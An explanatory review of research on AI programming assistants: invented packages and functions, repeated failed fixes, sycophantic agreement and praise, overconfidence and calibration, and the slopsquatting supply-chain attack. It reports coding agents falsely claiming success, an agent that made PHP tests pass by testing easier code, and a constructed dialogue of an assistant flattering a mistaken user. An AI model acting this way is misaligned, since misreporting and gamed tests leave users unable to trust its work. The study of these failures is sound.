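# Overconfident, repetitive and sycophantic answers from AI assistants in programming help, and their effect on user trust

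## What goes wrong when an assistant gives programming help?

An AI programming assistant is a chatbot or coding agent, built on a language model, that people ask for technical help, such as how to use a library, why a program crashes, or how to write a missing piece of code. Three faults recur in the answers. An assistant may present a nonexistent function or package as real, repeat a fix that has already failed, or praise and agree with a user who is mistaken. Researchers study how often each fault occurs and why. They also study how people respond, because a faulty answer does harm only when someone acts on it.

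In this invented conversation, a programmer wants to remove duplicate rows from a spreadsheet with Quillsheet, a fictional Python library. The assistant tells her to call `quillsheet.merge_duplicates(sheet)`, but Python raises an error because the module has no attribute `merge_duplicates`. She pastes the error into the chat and guesses that version 3 of the library renamed the function. The assistant replies, "You're absolutely right, great catch!" and tells her the new name is `combine_rows`. That call fails with the same error. The assistant apologises for the confusion and recommends `quillsheet.merge_duplicates(sheet)` again. Version 3 didn't rename anything, and Quillsheet has never had either function, so removing the duplicates takes a five-line loop.

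### The three faults, and ordinary bugs

AI assistants invent API names and package names. An API is the set of functions and parameters through which a program uses a library or service, and a package is a library that anyone can install by name from a public registry, such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Research papers call these inventions hallucinations. *A Systematic Literature Review of Code Hallucinations in LLMs* (Gao, Fan and colleagues, 2025) defines a hallucination as output that looks correct but relies on fabricated, non-existent or unsupported elements. One of its examples is a call to `np.linear_regression`, a function that the numerical library NumPy does not have. The paper also counts a program that uses bubble sort when the user asked for merge sort. Invented names are a narrower category and are easier to count, because researchers can check the registry or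 the library's source code to see whether a name exists.

Suppose instead that the assistant had written the loop, with functions that Quillsheet really has, but had compared only the first column, so that the program deleted rows that were not duplicates. That is an ordinary bug. Everything the code refers to exists and the logic is wrong. Gao and colleagues place the difference in the origin of the error, with hallucination coming from overgeneralisation and a confident guess under uncertainty, and they concede that the two are hard to tell apart in practice. The ordinary bug may well be the worse one to receive. An invented function usually fails on the first run, with an error that names it, while the faulty loop runs quietly and destroys data. (Invented packages are a different matter, since a stranger can register the name.)

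The invention would also matter less if the assistant warned users about it. Calibration is the match between an assistant's stated confidence and the share of its answers that are correct. If it is well calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives as 80% certain are right. An assistant is overconfident when its confidence is higher than that share, whether it states the confidence or implies it. Giving a line of code with no hedge, for example, implies high confidence. One wrong answer doesn't show that an assistant is overconfident, because a well-calibrated assistant that is 90% sure is still wrong one time in ten. Researchers therefore need many answers and a numerical measure to detect overconfidence.

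The second fault is the return to `merge_duplicates`. Potts and Sudhof (2026), in *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, call this pattern a "death spiral", a loop in which the user keeps asking or correcting while the output stays the same or nearly so. *A paradox of AI fluency* (2026) reprints their definition. The assistant is at fault for offering the fix again without explaining why it failed before. Trying again may be reasonable if the first attempt failed because of a typing error or a dropped connection. In a real session from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), which collected logs from open-source developers, a coding agent repeatedly changed the wrong animation parameter while the user corrected it. The session received a success score of 10 out of 100.

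The third fault is sycophancy. The dictionary entries that *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) collects mostly describe it as insincere praise of powerful people to gain something from them. Researchers on language models leave out the motive and use the word for fitting an answer to what the user believes or wants to hear, at the expense of accuracy. Their definition covers agreement as well as flattery.

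"You're absolutely right" answered two claims at once. The programmer was right that the function was missing, so agreeing with that was correct, but she was wrong about the renaming. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. A model that agrees with a user's claim that 18 − 12 is 5 is being sycophantic, while agreeing that it is 6 is genuine agreement. They count a case only when the model gives the right answer to a neutral version of the question, because otherwise sycophancy looks the same as ignorance. The Quillsheet transcript alone is not enough to tell which of the two occurred. Asking in a fresh chat whether version 3 renamed anything, without suggesting an answer, would help.

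Praise such as "Great catch" is separate from agreement. A model can disagree and still overpraise, or agree without praising, as Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2026) point out in *Sycophantic Praise*. They count praise as excessive to the extent that it exceeds what is warranted by the quality of the contribution and what one would expect of that person. For example, praise for simple arithmetic is fine for a five-year-old but excessive for an engineer. By this measure, 15.1% of responses from GPT-5.4 and 32.3% of those from DeepSeek V4 Flash contained excessive praise. The rate varied widely by subject, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 overpraised in 41.9% of its responses on moral reasoning but 0.3% of those on chemistry. They did not test programming. If programming questions with checkable answers behave like chemistry, excessive praise may be rare there, though asking for an opinion on a design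 is more like moral reasoning.

In their 2025 experiments, Vennemeyer and colleagues found that false agreement, correct agreement and praise correspond to different directions in a model's internal activations. Pushing the model along one direction changed the matching behaviour and left the others nearly untouched, so training an assistant not to flatter may not remove its false agreement. Users tend to notice the flattery. In a forum thread titled *You're absolutely right!*, users of the code editor Cursor complain that replies always open with those words, and one calls it "so alarming". The phrase is harmless when the user is right. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues more broadly that politeness and cooperative talk can resemble sycophancy and still be useful, and that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons.

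### How an answer comes about

A language model produces text one word or part of a word at a time, based on the conversation so far, including the question, any pasted error and the assistant's own earlier replies. Unless the assistant can search or run code, it has no way to look up whether `merge_duplicates` exists. The name is a likely continuation because it resembles thousands of real ones.

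So an assistant works only from the text it still has. On 26 March 2026 Anthropic changed its coding agent, Claude Code, to clear the model's older reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. A bug then caused the clearing to happen on every later turn. Anthropic said this made Claude "seem forgetful and repetitive", as quoted by the programmer Willison (2026), and traced users' reports of odd tool choices to the same bug. Lost text cannot explain all repetition, though, because in the Quillsheet conversation the assistant still had both the failed name and its error message.

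A model first learns from a very large body of text, then from example instructions with good answers. Preference training then adjusts the model towards answers that people, or a model of their choices, rate higher. This last stage strongly influences the assistant's manner, such as how warm or certain it sounds. If raters favour answers that agree with them, the training can reinforce agreement as well as accuracy.

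A plain chatbot only writes text, so the programmer has to run the code. A coding agent edits files and runs commands itself over many steps; in the sessions that Baumann and colleagues collected, more than 45% of the agents' actions were shell commands. An agent that ran the Quillsheet line would have found that the function was missing before the programmer did. Running code removes many inventions if the agent runs the relevant code and reports the result accurately. But agents often misreport results, and false claims of success are a common form of overconfidence among them. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, examined 16,118 episodes in which a developer objected to what an agent had done. In 22.58% of them, the agent had misreported its own work, typically by claiming success for something that the developer's next message showed to be broken.

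### Trust and reliance

Trust is a user's belief that the assistant will be right or act in their interest, while reliance is what the user does with the answer. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) describe trust as an attitude and reliance as observable behaviour. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) makes much the same distinction, defining trust as a willingness to accept vulnerability to another party. An answer can be good or bad, and the user can follow it or ignore it, which gives four cases. The table below uses the names from *Determinants of LLM-assisted Decision-Making* (2024), with examples that continue the constructed conversation.

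| | The user follows the answer | The user ignores the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Good answer | Appropriate reliance: she runs a loop that works | Under-reliance: she discards the working loop and spends an hour on her own |
| Bad answer | Over-reliance: she runs the loop that deletes good rows | Appropriate reliance: she checks the documentation, finds no such function and moves on |

The table does not include trust, and trust does not determine which cell a case falls into. A developer on a deadline may paste in code she doubts, and a colleague who admires the assistant may still test every line. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) lists saving time and reducing workload among the factors other than trust that affect reliance. A link between trust and reliance is still plausible. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) hypothesizes that people with high trust accept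 more wrong recommendations and that people with low trust reject more right ones. But a survey in which trust falls does not by itself show that people follow fewer bad answers.

Counting how often people follow advice is also not enough to measure appropriate reliance. Someone who accepts everything from an assistant that is right 95% of the time will get good results, but Raees and Papangelis would not call this reliance appropriate, because the user is not telling good advice from bad. Their concepts may not fully carry over to programming. Of the 22 experimental studies they reviewed, 20 used novices, and common settings were education, business and leisure. Most of this work also treats advice as something to accept or reject, whereas a programmer can run an answer before deciding, or keep only part of it.

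### What kinds of evidence exist

Benchmarks give every model the same tasks and score the output, usually automatically. They suit questions like how often a model invents packages, since a program can check each name against a registry. They are worse at measuring whether the help was useful. METR (2025), an organisation that measures AI capabilities, had an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempt real software issues. The agent passed the maintainers' tests on 38% of them, but when METR reviewed a subset of the submissions by hand, none was fit to merge as it stood. The model is now old, so the result is weak evidence about current ones, but automatic scoring in general can miss the gap between passing tests and usable code. *Saving SWE-Bench* (2025) adds that benchmarks built from GitHub issues do not reflect how developers write to a chat assistant, and argues that they overstate ability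 as a result. To detect repetition or agreement under pressure, a benchmark also needs a scripted user who replies.

Controlled experiments can show cause and effect because the researcher varies one thing, such as a warning beside the code, assigns people to conditions at random and compares what they do. However, the setup is artificial. Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) make this point in *From Preventive to Reactive* about Serafini and colleagues' experiment on security warnings, which used manipulated ChatGPT responses and one-time tasks.

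Researchers usually study trust through surveys and interviews because these capture what people believe, but what people report can differ from what they do. Bappy and colleagues interviewed 15 professional engineers and then watched them code with an assistant. None put a security requirement in the first prompt, even those who had just explained the relevant vulnerability in the interview. The sample is too small to estimate a rate for the profession, but the gap is a good reason to be somewhat suspicious of survey answers about careful checking.

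Baumann and colleagues gathered logs of almost 18,000 real coding-agent sessions, in which users pushed back after roughly 46% of prompts. Some of that pushback may not reflect an agent's error, because a correction may simply supply something the user forgot to mention. The data cover only developers who opted in to public logging and omit sessions whose output the user abandoned entirely, so they probably overstate success. Tang and colleagues analysed 20,574 sessions, but 5,785 of those came from an early release of the same collection, so the two studies are not independent.

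Problems are also hard to spot in logs when the user never objects. Potts and Sudhof had a language model label 100,000 general ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. In 79% of the conversations that went wrong, the user gave no overt sign of a problem. The figure was 50% among those with more than one user turn. When they gave 2,000 of the opening messages to newer models, failures were much rarer. Most were still invisible, but this test had no user present to complain. One pattern they describe is the "confidence trap", in which the assistant gives a wrong answer with certainty and the user accepts it without challenge, so the log looks like one from a satisfied user.

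## How often do assistants invent packages and functions, and why?

In the Quillsheet conversation, the assistant invented a function. Assistants can also tell programmers to install packages that aren't in any registry, or call real functions with invented parameters. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods for Detection and Mitigation* (Miranda-Pena, Reeson and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model passed the option `punctuation_pattern`, which doesn't exist, to `CountVectorizer`, a real word-counting tool in the Python library scikit-learn.

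Like an invented function, an invented package normally causes an error. The error occurs during installation, but only if nobody has registered the package's name. If a stranger has registered it, the installation succeeds and the stranger's code can run on the programmer's machine. This risk is probably one reason the largest studies count invented packages.

### Invented packages in 2024

The usual baseline comes from *We Have a Package for You!* (Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues, 2024). The researchers gave 16 models programming tasks in Python and JavaScript and collected 576,000 code samples. About half of the prompts were popular Stack Overflow questions, and a language model wrote the rest from descriptions of widely downloaded packages. Only 7% of the answers contained an install command, so the researchers also asked each model which packages its code needed, much as a user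 would after an import error. They then compared the names with all packages listed on PyPI and npm in January 2024.

The commercial models, all from OpenAI's GPT series, invented 5.2% of the packages they named, while the open models invented 21.7%. GPT-4 Turbo had the lowest rate, at 3.59%. In total, the models invented 205,474 different package names.

They also reran 500 prompts that had led to an invented package, ten times each, using four of the models and only Python. In 43% of cases the same invented name came back all ten times, and in 39% it never came back. Asking again is a poor way to check a package name, because an invented name may come back every time.

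### The 2026 replication

In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same prompts to five newer models in late April 2026 and collected 199,840 answers, one per prompt from each model. The fourth version of the paper, from November 2026, replaces all earlier figures. The earlier versions used old lists of package names and counted some correct import lines as inventions. Fixing both problems lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

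For the new version, Churilov queried the live registries. A name counted as missing only if two separate lookup services for the registry both failed to find it, in two rounds at least 12 hours apart. Because the models had given their answers half a year earlier, Churilov also checked when each existing package was created, and still counted the name as invented if the package was created after the answer.

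| Model | Invented, % of package mentions | Python only | JavaScript only | Answers with an invented package, % | Answers with no usable code, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 3.63 | 4.38 | 2.04 | 2.34 | 1.27 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.09 | 5.13 | 1.67 | 2.75 | 18.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 4.77 | 5.64 | 2.74 | 3.39 | 8.11 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 4.80 | 5.51 | 2.93 | 2.66 | 1.97 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 5.02 | 5.95 | 2.67 | 2.15 | 31.51 |

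GPT-5.4-mini has the highest rate of invented packages per mention and the lowest per answer. It refused or returned no usable code for almost a third of the prompts, and an answer without code cannot contain an invented package. Leaving those answers out raises its rate per answer to about 3.1%, in the middle of the five models. Churilov ran it at its minimal reasoning setting to save money, so it may do better in normal use.

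All five rates per mention lie between GPT-4 Turbo's 3.59% and the 5.2% average for commercial models in 2024. I would be careful about concluding from these rates that commercial models have barely improved or that open models have caught up.

Churilov counted only packages in install commands and import lines, while Spracklen and colleagues also counted packages that a model listed on request. The prompts have been public since January 2025, so the newer models may have trained on them, which would make their rates of invention look lower than they are. The open models of 2024 were mostly small, while DeepSeek V3.2 competes with the leading commercial models. Churilov warns that smaller open models still in use may invent packages at the 2024 rate.

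The five models together invented 2.28% to 3.10% of the packages they mentioned on Stack Overflow questions, compared with 4.79% to 5.44% on tasks written by a language model. Every model invented packages more often in Python than in JavaScript, which reverses the 2024 result.

Churilov, the study's sole author, is an independent researcher who paid for nearly all of it and used Claude, Anthropic's model, to write analysis code and draft the text. The study tested models that answer from memory, not coding agents that can search a registry or read documentation, which might invent far fewer packages.

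The rate per answer is the more useful figure for a programmer. If a share *p* of answers contains an invented package and errors are independent, the chance that at least one of 30 answers contains one is 1 − (1 − *p*)³⁰. This is about 48% for the lowest rate in the table and 64% for the highest. Churilov's separate rates for each language give 69% to 84% for someone who asks only about Python and 16% to 28% for someone who asks only about JavaScript.

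Errors are probably not independent, though. Thirty questions from one person tend to concern the same project and the same few libraries, and the repeat test of 2024 suggests that some prompts lead to an invention every time. When errors cluster, fewer people see one, but those who do see several. If one programmer in ten received all the inventions, that programmer would almost certainly see one within 30 answers and the other nine would see none. A programmer picked at random would then have about a 10% chance of seeing one, although the average would still be between 0.6 and 1.0 bad answers in every 30.

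### Why models produce the same wrong names

Spracklen and colleagues tested several simple explanations for invented package names, and most of them failed. Packages that had been removed from PyPI made up only 0.17% of the invented Python names. Spelling slips explain few of them, because only 13.4% of the names were within two characters of a real package and almost half differed by six or more. Models invented more names at higher randomness settings, but restricting them to their most likely next words did not reduce the rate, so the invented name is often the model's first choice. Confusion between languages explains a little more, as 8.7% of the invented Python names were real JavaScript packages.

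Any explanation also has to account for models from different companies inventing the same package names. All five models Churilov tested invented the same 104 names, 88 for PyPI and 16 for npm. Still, most of the 2,282 invented names in the full collection came from only one model or a few.

One proposed cause is that models mistake module names for package names. A Python package can have one name for installation and another for use in code. For example, programmers install scikit-learn but write `import sklearn`. Churilov suggests that tutorials and forum posts often refer to a package by its module name or an informal name, and that models then wrongly use this name in install commands. The same mismatch can lead researchers to count a correct import line as an invention. Of the names on Churilov's earlier shared list, 26 were there only because of correct import lines. Version 4 removes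 such cases with a table of about 1,157 known name pairs, but rarer ones still count as inventions.

Models also seem to extend naming conventions too far. On npm, an organisation can publish all its packages under a common prefix. OpenTelemetry, a toolkit for monitoring software, has 170 packages under its prefix, and in one answer Claude Haiku 4.5 imported a real one alongside one that does not exist. The web framework Ember uses prefixed names for parts of its own code, which come with the main package, but models recommend installing some of them separately. Churilov thinks that Python's mixture of hyphens, underscores and dots leaves more room for such errors. That alone can't explain why models now do worse on Python than on npm, because Python's names were just as mixed in 2024. Churilov attributes the change to newer models having learned npm's conventions better, but nobody has tested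 this.

Different companies' models may make the same mistakes because they learned the same imprecise names from shared training text, such as tutorials. DeepSeek V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini overlap the most, sharing 344 of 1,005 names. But similar naming habits could produce the same overlap without any shared text, and Churilov's data can't show which explanation is correct.

These causes affect which name a model produces, but it offers a name at all partly because its training rewards guessing. Gao and colleagues add that training on example answers shows a model what to write but gives no explicit signal about what it must not write.

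### Slopsquatting

Slopsquatting means registering a malicious package under a name that assistants tend to invent. The attacker asks assistants ordinary programming questions, notes which recommended packages do not exist, and publishes malware under one of those names. A programmer who later gets the same recommendation and follows it installs the malware. The attacker does not have to break into the assistant or the victim's computer. Anyone with an email address can publish on PyPI or npm, and neither registry reviews a newcomer's first upload. Churilov estimates that a search as large as the one in the 2026 study costs about $1,160 in model fees.

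Names that several models invent are the most useful to an attacker, since registering one name can reach users of all those models. But outsiders cannot register every name. Four of the 16 shared npm names fall under a prefix that belongs to Ember, and Socket, a software security company, judged that the other 12 could be registered. PyPI also blocks some names.

An accident let Churilov test whether publishing invented names attracts attackers. Churilov sent the shared list privately to PyPI's security team and to Socket on 29 April 2026, then uploaded it to a public repository by mistake the next day. It stayed there until November. Churilov could then compare its names with invented names that had never been public.

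In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 invented names, or 1.1%. One was among the 104 on the public list, and 24 were among the other 2,178. The main comparison, which Churilov fixed before looking at the registries, was between public and unpublished names of similar length and frequency. People had registered 0 of the 87 public names and 2 of the 101 unpublished ones. Publication had no visible effect, but the groups were so small that the study was likely to detect only a large one, such as a rise from 1% to about 10.5%. Few attackers may have seen the list, as the archived copy had only 20 downloads.

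At least one of the 25 packages contained malware, which npm removed. Churilov did not inspect 22 others. A registration does not prove an attack, because researchers and defenders also reserve names, and a developer may choose the same plausible name for a genuine package. A clearer warning is that the models suggested at least 23 names that had already hosted malware before the registries removed it.

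Spracklen and colleagues cite a test by Lanyado, who published a package under an invented name and found that people downloaded it. This shows that the attack is feasible, but none of this evidence establishes how many programmers install such packages or how often they are harmed.

### Invented functions and parameters

Invented functions are harder to count than invented packages because no single registry lists them all, and whether a function exists can depend on the version of the library. The available studies are smaller, and the rates they report vary widely with the task.

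In *XREPOTEST*, the broadest recent study, Le Quang, Cao Van and colleagues (2026) asked 14 models to write unit tests for 3,642 functions from open-source projects in Rust, Go, Julia, PHP and Ruby. Unit tests are short programs that check whether a function behaves as it should. For three of the models (Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GPT-OSS-120B), they sorted the failures by cause, applying rules to the error logs. They did this once with prompts that contained little more than the function itself and once with prompts that contained the whole file around it.

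Their results for Go look like a trade. With the whole file, invented packages fell from 23.2% to 3.9% of all inventions, while invented functions rose from 71.2% to 85.9%. But these are shares of a total that also shrank, from 18.89% to 14.35% of all the tests. Multiplying the two sets of figures, on the assumption that they cover the same runs, gives the share of all tests that failed for each reason:

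| Language | Invented package, % of tests (function only → whole file) | Invented function | Wrong parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 4.4 → 0.6 | 13.4 → 12.3 | 1.0 → 1.5 |
| Rust | 37.4 → 26.3 | 8.1 → 6.9 | 2.2 → 2.5 |
| Ruby | 32.4 → 32.5 | 8.1 → 7.7 | 1.3 → 1.2 |
| Julia | 15.7 → 19.4 | 16.5 → 19.6 | 15.7 → 11.0 |
| PHP | 31.6 → 37.5 | 3.6 → 2.7 | 0.3 → 0.0 |

In Go, the extra context removed most of the invented packages but hardly changed the number of invented functions. Le Quang and colleagues think the model learns from the file which packages to import, then makes up plausible methods for the real types it finds there. In one Go test, written without the extra context, GPT-5.2 referred to a field called `Occurrences`. The type had a field called `occurrences`, but in Go the lower-case initial makes it private to its package.

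Go is not typical. The whole file also helped in Rust, but it made no difference to invented packages in Ruby and came with more of them in Julia and PHP. These rates are much higher than Churilov's, partly because the task is harder. A test has to fit into a project whose code the model may never have seen. Gao and colleagues expect more inventions in private code, because the model has had little or no chance to learn the names.

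Models can still invent code when told which function to use. Tileria, Pârțachi and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Inspector*, asked two open models to replace outdated function calls in 51 pieces of Android code, and named the new function in the prompt. Qwen2.5 invented something in 26 of the 51 answers and Codestral in 21. The errors were in the surrounding code that prepares the call. In one answer, a model used a constant called `CONTENT_TYPE_STREAM`, which Android does not have, and called a method from an older class on an object that lacks it. Calls to methods that the object lacks were about twice as common as invented constants, classes and other standalone names. The sample is small and neither model is a leading one, so the rates are a poor guide to how often current assistants do this.

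Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested Python code from older models on three benchmarks that require libraries. For three small open models, between 5.4% and 22.2% of answers failed with the kinds of error that invented names or parameters cause. (The paper's abstract gives 8.1% to 40% of responses, which is hard to reconcile with this.) Even the lower figures probably include some answers that invented nothing. The researchers examined 200 such failures from each benchmark by hand, and on two of the benchmarks they traced more than a third to unclear prompts or missing details about the data. For example, code that expects a table will crash if it receives a plain array.

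### What reduces invented names

Looking up every package in the registry before recommending it saves the user some time but doesn't protect against slopsquatting, because a malicious package passes the check once the attacker has registered it. The lookup would catch nearly all of the names in the 2026 study, since 2,257 of the 2,282 were still unregistered in November, but the installer would also fail to find those packages. Spracklen and colleagues consider a list of well-known packages more effective, though someone has to maintain it and it will exclude good packages that are new or obscure.

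Another approach is to give the model better information before it answers. Spracklen and colleagues searched a database of popular packages for the five descriptions closest to each question and added them to the prompt. This reduced the rate of invented packages in two small models, from 16.14% to 12.24% for DeepSeek Coder and from 26.28% to 13.40% for CodeLlama. Asking the models to check their own package names reduced the rates less, to 13.04% and 25.51%, and CodeLlama tended to label almost any name valid.

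Further training on answers without invented packages reduced the rate of invented packages more than any other single method, to 2.66% for DeepSeek Coder and 10.27% for CodeLlama. But both models also became worse at programming. The share of standard problems that DeepSeek Coder solved on the first attempt fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, a loss that outweighs the benefit for most users. CodeLlama's share fell less, from 19.6% to 16.4%.

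Spracklen and other colleagues have since worked on unlearning, which means training a model to stop producing particular outputs. According to Churilov, their method uses the registry to label each name as valid or invented. An attacker who registers an invented name before the labelling can therefore get it labelled as valid, and the training would not remove it. This would be rare at the registration rate Churilov measured, about 1% in six months. The damage to DeepSeek Coder is a reason to measure programming ability as well as how often a model invents names when retraining it for this purpose.

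Developers can catch some invented functions and parameters with static analysis, which examines code without running it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues tested two common Python tools, Mypy and Pyright, and grammar rules they generated from library documentation. Static analysis found between 14% and 85% of the invented library features, depending on the model and the benchmark. It also raised many false alarms. On one benchmark, about seven in ten of the answers that Pyright flagged from the three larger models had no error.

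From the hand-checked sample, the researchers judged that static analysis could in principle catch 77% of the cases on one benchmark, 70.5% on another and 48.5% on the third. On the same samples, Mypy and Pyright together had flagged only 37.6%, 4% and 10% for the right reason. Some errors will always escape static analysis because they depend on data that exists only when the program runs, but better tracking of how values change inside a program would catch many of the others. These upper limits are for Python, which lets a variable change its type as the program runs. Such errors are easier to catch in stricter languages like Go and Rust, where the compiler itself rejects a call to a function that doesn't exist.

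Finding an invention is also easier than fixing it. Miranda-Pena and colleagues gave faulty code and Pyright's output to a second model, o3-mini, and asked it to repair the code. For GPT-4's answers on one benchmark, the share that ran without crashing rose from 76.8% to 82.1%, but the share that was correct rose only from 47.7% to 48.7%. o3-mini did slightly better without Pyright's help. The researchers also used their grammar to block invalid library calls while a model was still writing. Inventions fell for all three open models on one benchmark, but results were mixed on the other two benchmarks. Answers took about 12 seconds longer on average.

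Official documentation can make a more reliable checker where it is complete. Tileria and colleagues built one from the published Android specification. It raised no false alarms and found 73% of the inventions by Qwen2.5 and 90% of those by Codestral. GPT-5 mini, given the same job, found 67% and 56%, with many false alarms. This fits the rest of the evidence on remedies, in which a list of what exists is a better check than a model's opinion, provided that the list is complete and nobody hostile can add to it. Android's specification meets both conditions, but hostile users can add packages to a public registry.

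Running the code helps most with functions. Le Quang and colleagues let a Claude Code agent explore each project and compile, run and correct its tests. On a subset of the functions, the share of tests that passed rose in all five languages, for example from 42.6% to 98.4% in Go and from 30% to 78.6% in Ruby. In PHP it rose from 48.3% to 59.8%, but the share of tests that called the intended function fell from 98.9% to 27.6%. The agent had often tested something easier, so a passing PHP test is weak evidence that it understood the function it was supposed to use.

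Running code doesn't protect against a malicious package, which can do its damage during installation, before any test runs. If an agent installs packages without asking, a person also loses the chance to look up the name first. Someone or something therefore has to check each package before it is installed, including who published it, how old it is and whether other people use it.

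## Does an assistant know when its code is wrong?

Running the code doesn't catch every mistake, but an assistant could help users avoid some of the others by telling them which answers are doubtful. The Quillsheet assistant gave no such warning and recommended `merge_duplicates` as firmly after the error as before it.

Here, an assistant "knows" when its code is wrong to the extent that it shows less confidence in wrong answers than in right ones. Its confidence can be judged from the probabilities the model computes as it writes, a number it states when asked, or its tone, and these can disagree.

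### Where confidence comes from

A model computes a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that it writes. In *Fine-grained Approaches for Confidence Calibration of LLMs in Automated Code Revision*, Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared five ways of turning these probabilities into one figure for a piece of code, using 14 models that repaired or revised code. Suppose a line has ten tokens, and the model gave nine of them a probability of 0.99 and the first part of the function's name only 0.30. The ordinary average is 0.92, and the geometric mean (the tenth root of the ten probabilities multiplied together) is 0.88. Both figures make the line look safe, although a wrong function name would break it. The lowest probability, 0.30, shows that the name is uncertain. In the study, using the lowest probability worked best throughout.

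Code to which the model assigns a low probability may still be correct, because there may be several correct ways to write the same thing. The model can also assign a high probability to something it has invented. When Spracklen and colleagues repeated prompts that had produced an invented package name, the same name often appeared all ten times.

A simpler approach is to ask the assistant how confident it is. Siddiq, Rahman and Santos (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Security Calibration in Large Language Models for Code*, had models write code and then asked them, in a separate request, for the probability that the code was correct or secure. This works with any assistant, even if its provider hides the token probabilities. But the model generates its answer as text, so the number it gives may not match the probabilities behind the code.

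Most users get neither figure and have to go by tone. "This will fix it" implies more confidence than "this might fix it", but researchers can't score tone until someone assigns each phrase a percentage. Studies of calibration in code therefore tend to use numbers. Whether users take notice of hedges is a separate question.

### How researchers score confidence

Suppose an assistant gives *N* answers. For answer *i*, let *pᵢ* be its confidence, and let *yᵢ* be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the two:

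Brier score = (1/*N*) × Σ (*pᵢ* − *yᵢ*)²

Expected calibration error, or ECE, works on groups of answers. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, often ten bins of equal width, and compare each bin's average confidence *cₖ* with the share of its answers that are correct, *aₖ*. They then average the differences, weighting each bin by its number of answers *nₖ*:

ECE = Σ (*nₖ*/*N*) × |*aₖ* − *cₖ*|

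Both scores run from 0, which is best, to 1.

An agent that always estimates its chance of success at 77% but succeeds on 22% of its tasks has a squared error of (0.77 − 1)² ≈ 0.053 on each success and 0.77² ≈ 0.593 on each failure. Its Brier score is the average of these errors over all tasks, 0.22 × 0.053 + 0.78 × 0.593 ≈ 0.47. If it always estimated 22% instead, its Brier score would be 0.22 × 0.78² + 0.78 × 0.22² ≈ 0.17, and its expected calibration error (ECE) would fall from 0.55 to 0.

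The agent that always says 22% is perfectly calibrated, but its estimates don't help a programmer decide which answers to check. To be useful for that, its confidence has to differ between successes and failures. Researchers call this discrimination and usually measure it with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure (ties count as half). An AUROC of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

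### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, applied these measures to coding agents. They drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of real software changes that average 107 lines across about four files. Agents built on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. For each attempt, a second agent built on the same model estimated the probability of success. It could read the files and version history but could not run code or tests.

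It gave estimates before the work began, at three points during the work, and after seeing the finished patch. In a further condition, it was told to look for bugs in the finished patch before giving an estimate.

| Model | Tasks solved, % | Average estimate before the work, % | After seeing the patch, % | After looking for bugs, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 77 | 62 |
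| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 61 | 47 |

(Kaddour and colleagues give some of these as overestimates, which the table adds to the success rate.)

Every average in the table is at least 20 percentage points too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of the estimates for failed tasks were 70% or higher, while only 11% of those for solved tasks were below 30%. Gemini's Brier score after seeing the patch was 0.65, worse than the 0.47 for an agent that always estimates 77%. Its estimates varied widely but were almost unrelated to which patches worked.

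All three models were slightly worse at distinguishing their successes from their failures after the patch than before the work, even though the finished patch gave them something concrete to judge. AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.58 for GPT, from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude and from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini. With 100 tasks the uncertainty is large, and none of these differences is statistically significant on its own. It is safer to conclude that seeing the patch didn't noticeably help than that it did harm.

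Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch distracts from how hard the task is. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to the web browser qutebrowser. Before the work began, the estimating agent put the chance of success at 45% and identified the main risk, which was that the patch would need the exact name of a setting in Chromium, the software underneath. After reading a tidy-looking patch, the agent raised its estimate to 82%, but the patch failed.

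Confidence tended to fall during the work. Between checkpoints a quarter and three quarters of the way through, the average estimate dropped from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. The 17% is below Claude's real success rate, so the paper's abstract is not quite right to describe overconfidence as universal. GPT's confidence dropped about as much on tasks that succeeded as on tasks that failed, and Claude's fell slightly further on the tasks it went on to solve. Gemini's discrimination, or how well its estimates separated successes from failures, did improve over the same period, from 0.49 to 0.64. For GPT and Claude, a rule that stops an agent when its confidence drops would probably discard good work about as often as bad.

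The tasks were hard, so the result may not hold for easier ones. An agent that estimates its chance of success at about 70% on any kind of task would look well calibrated on a set of tasks where it succeeds 70% of the time. The experiment also does not show how confident an agent would be, or should be, after running the tests. Newer models have since replaced all three that were tested, and the size of the gap may have changed.

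### Looking for bugs, and recalibrating

Asking an agent to look for bugs gave the best calibration of any single prompt. Compared with an ordinary review of the patch, it reduced expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. It also cost more, at about $0.52 per task against $0.23.

One patch that failed, for the library catalogue OpenLibrary, added a missing field to the list of data the program fetches. The ordinary reviewer called this consistent with the surrounding code and gave the patch an 85% chance of being correct. The bug-hunting reviewer gave it 25%, having read further and found that a later function would leave the field out of the output anyway.

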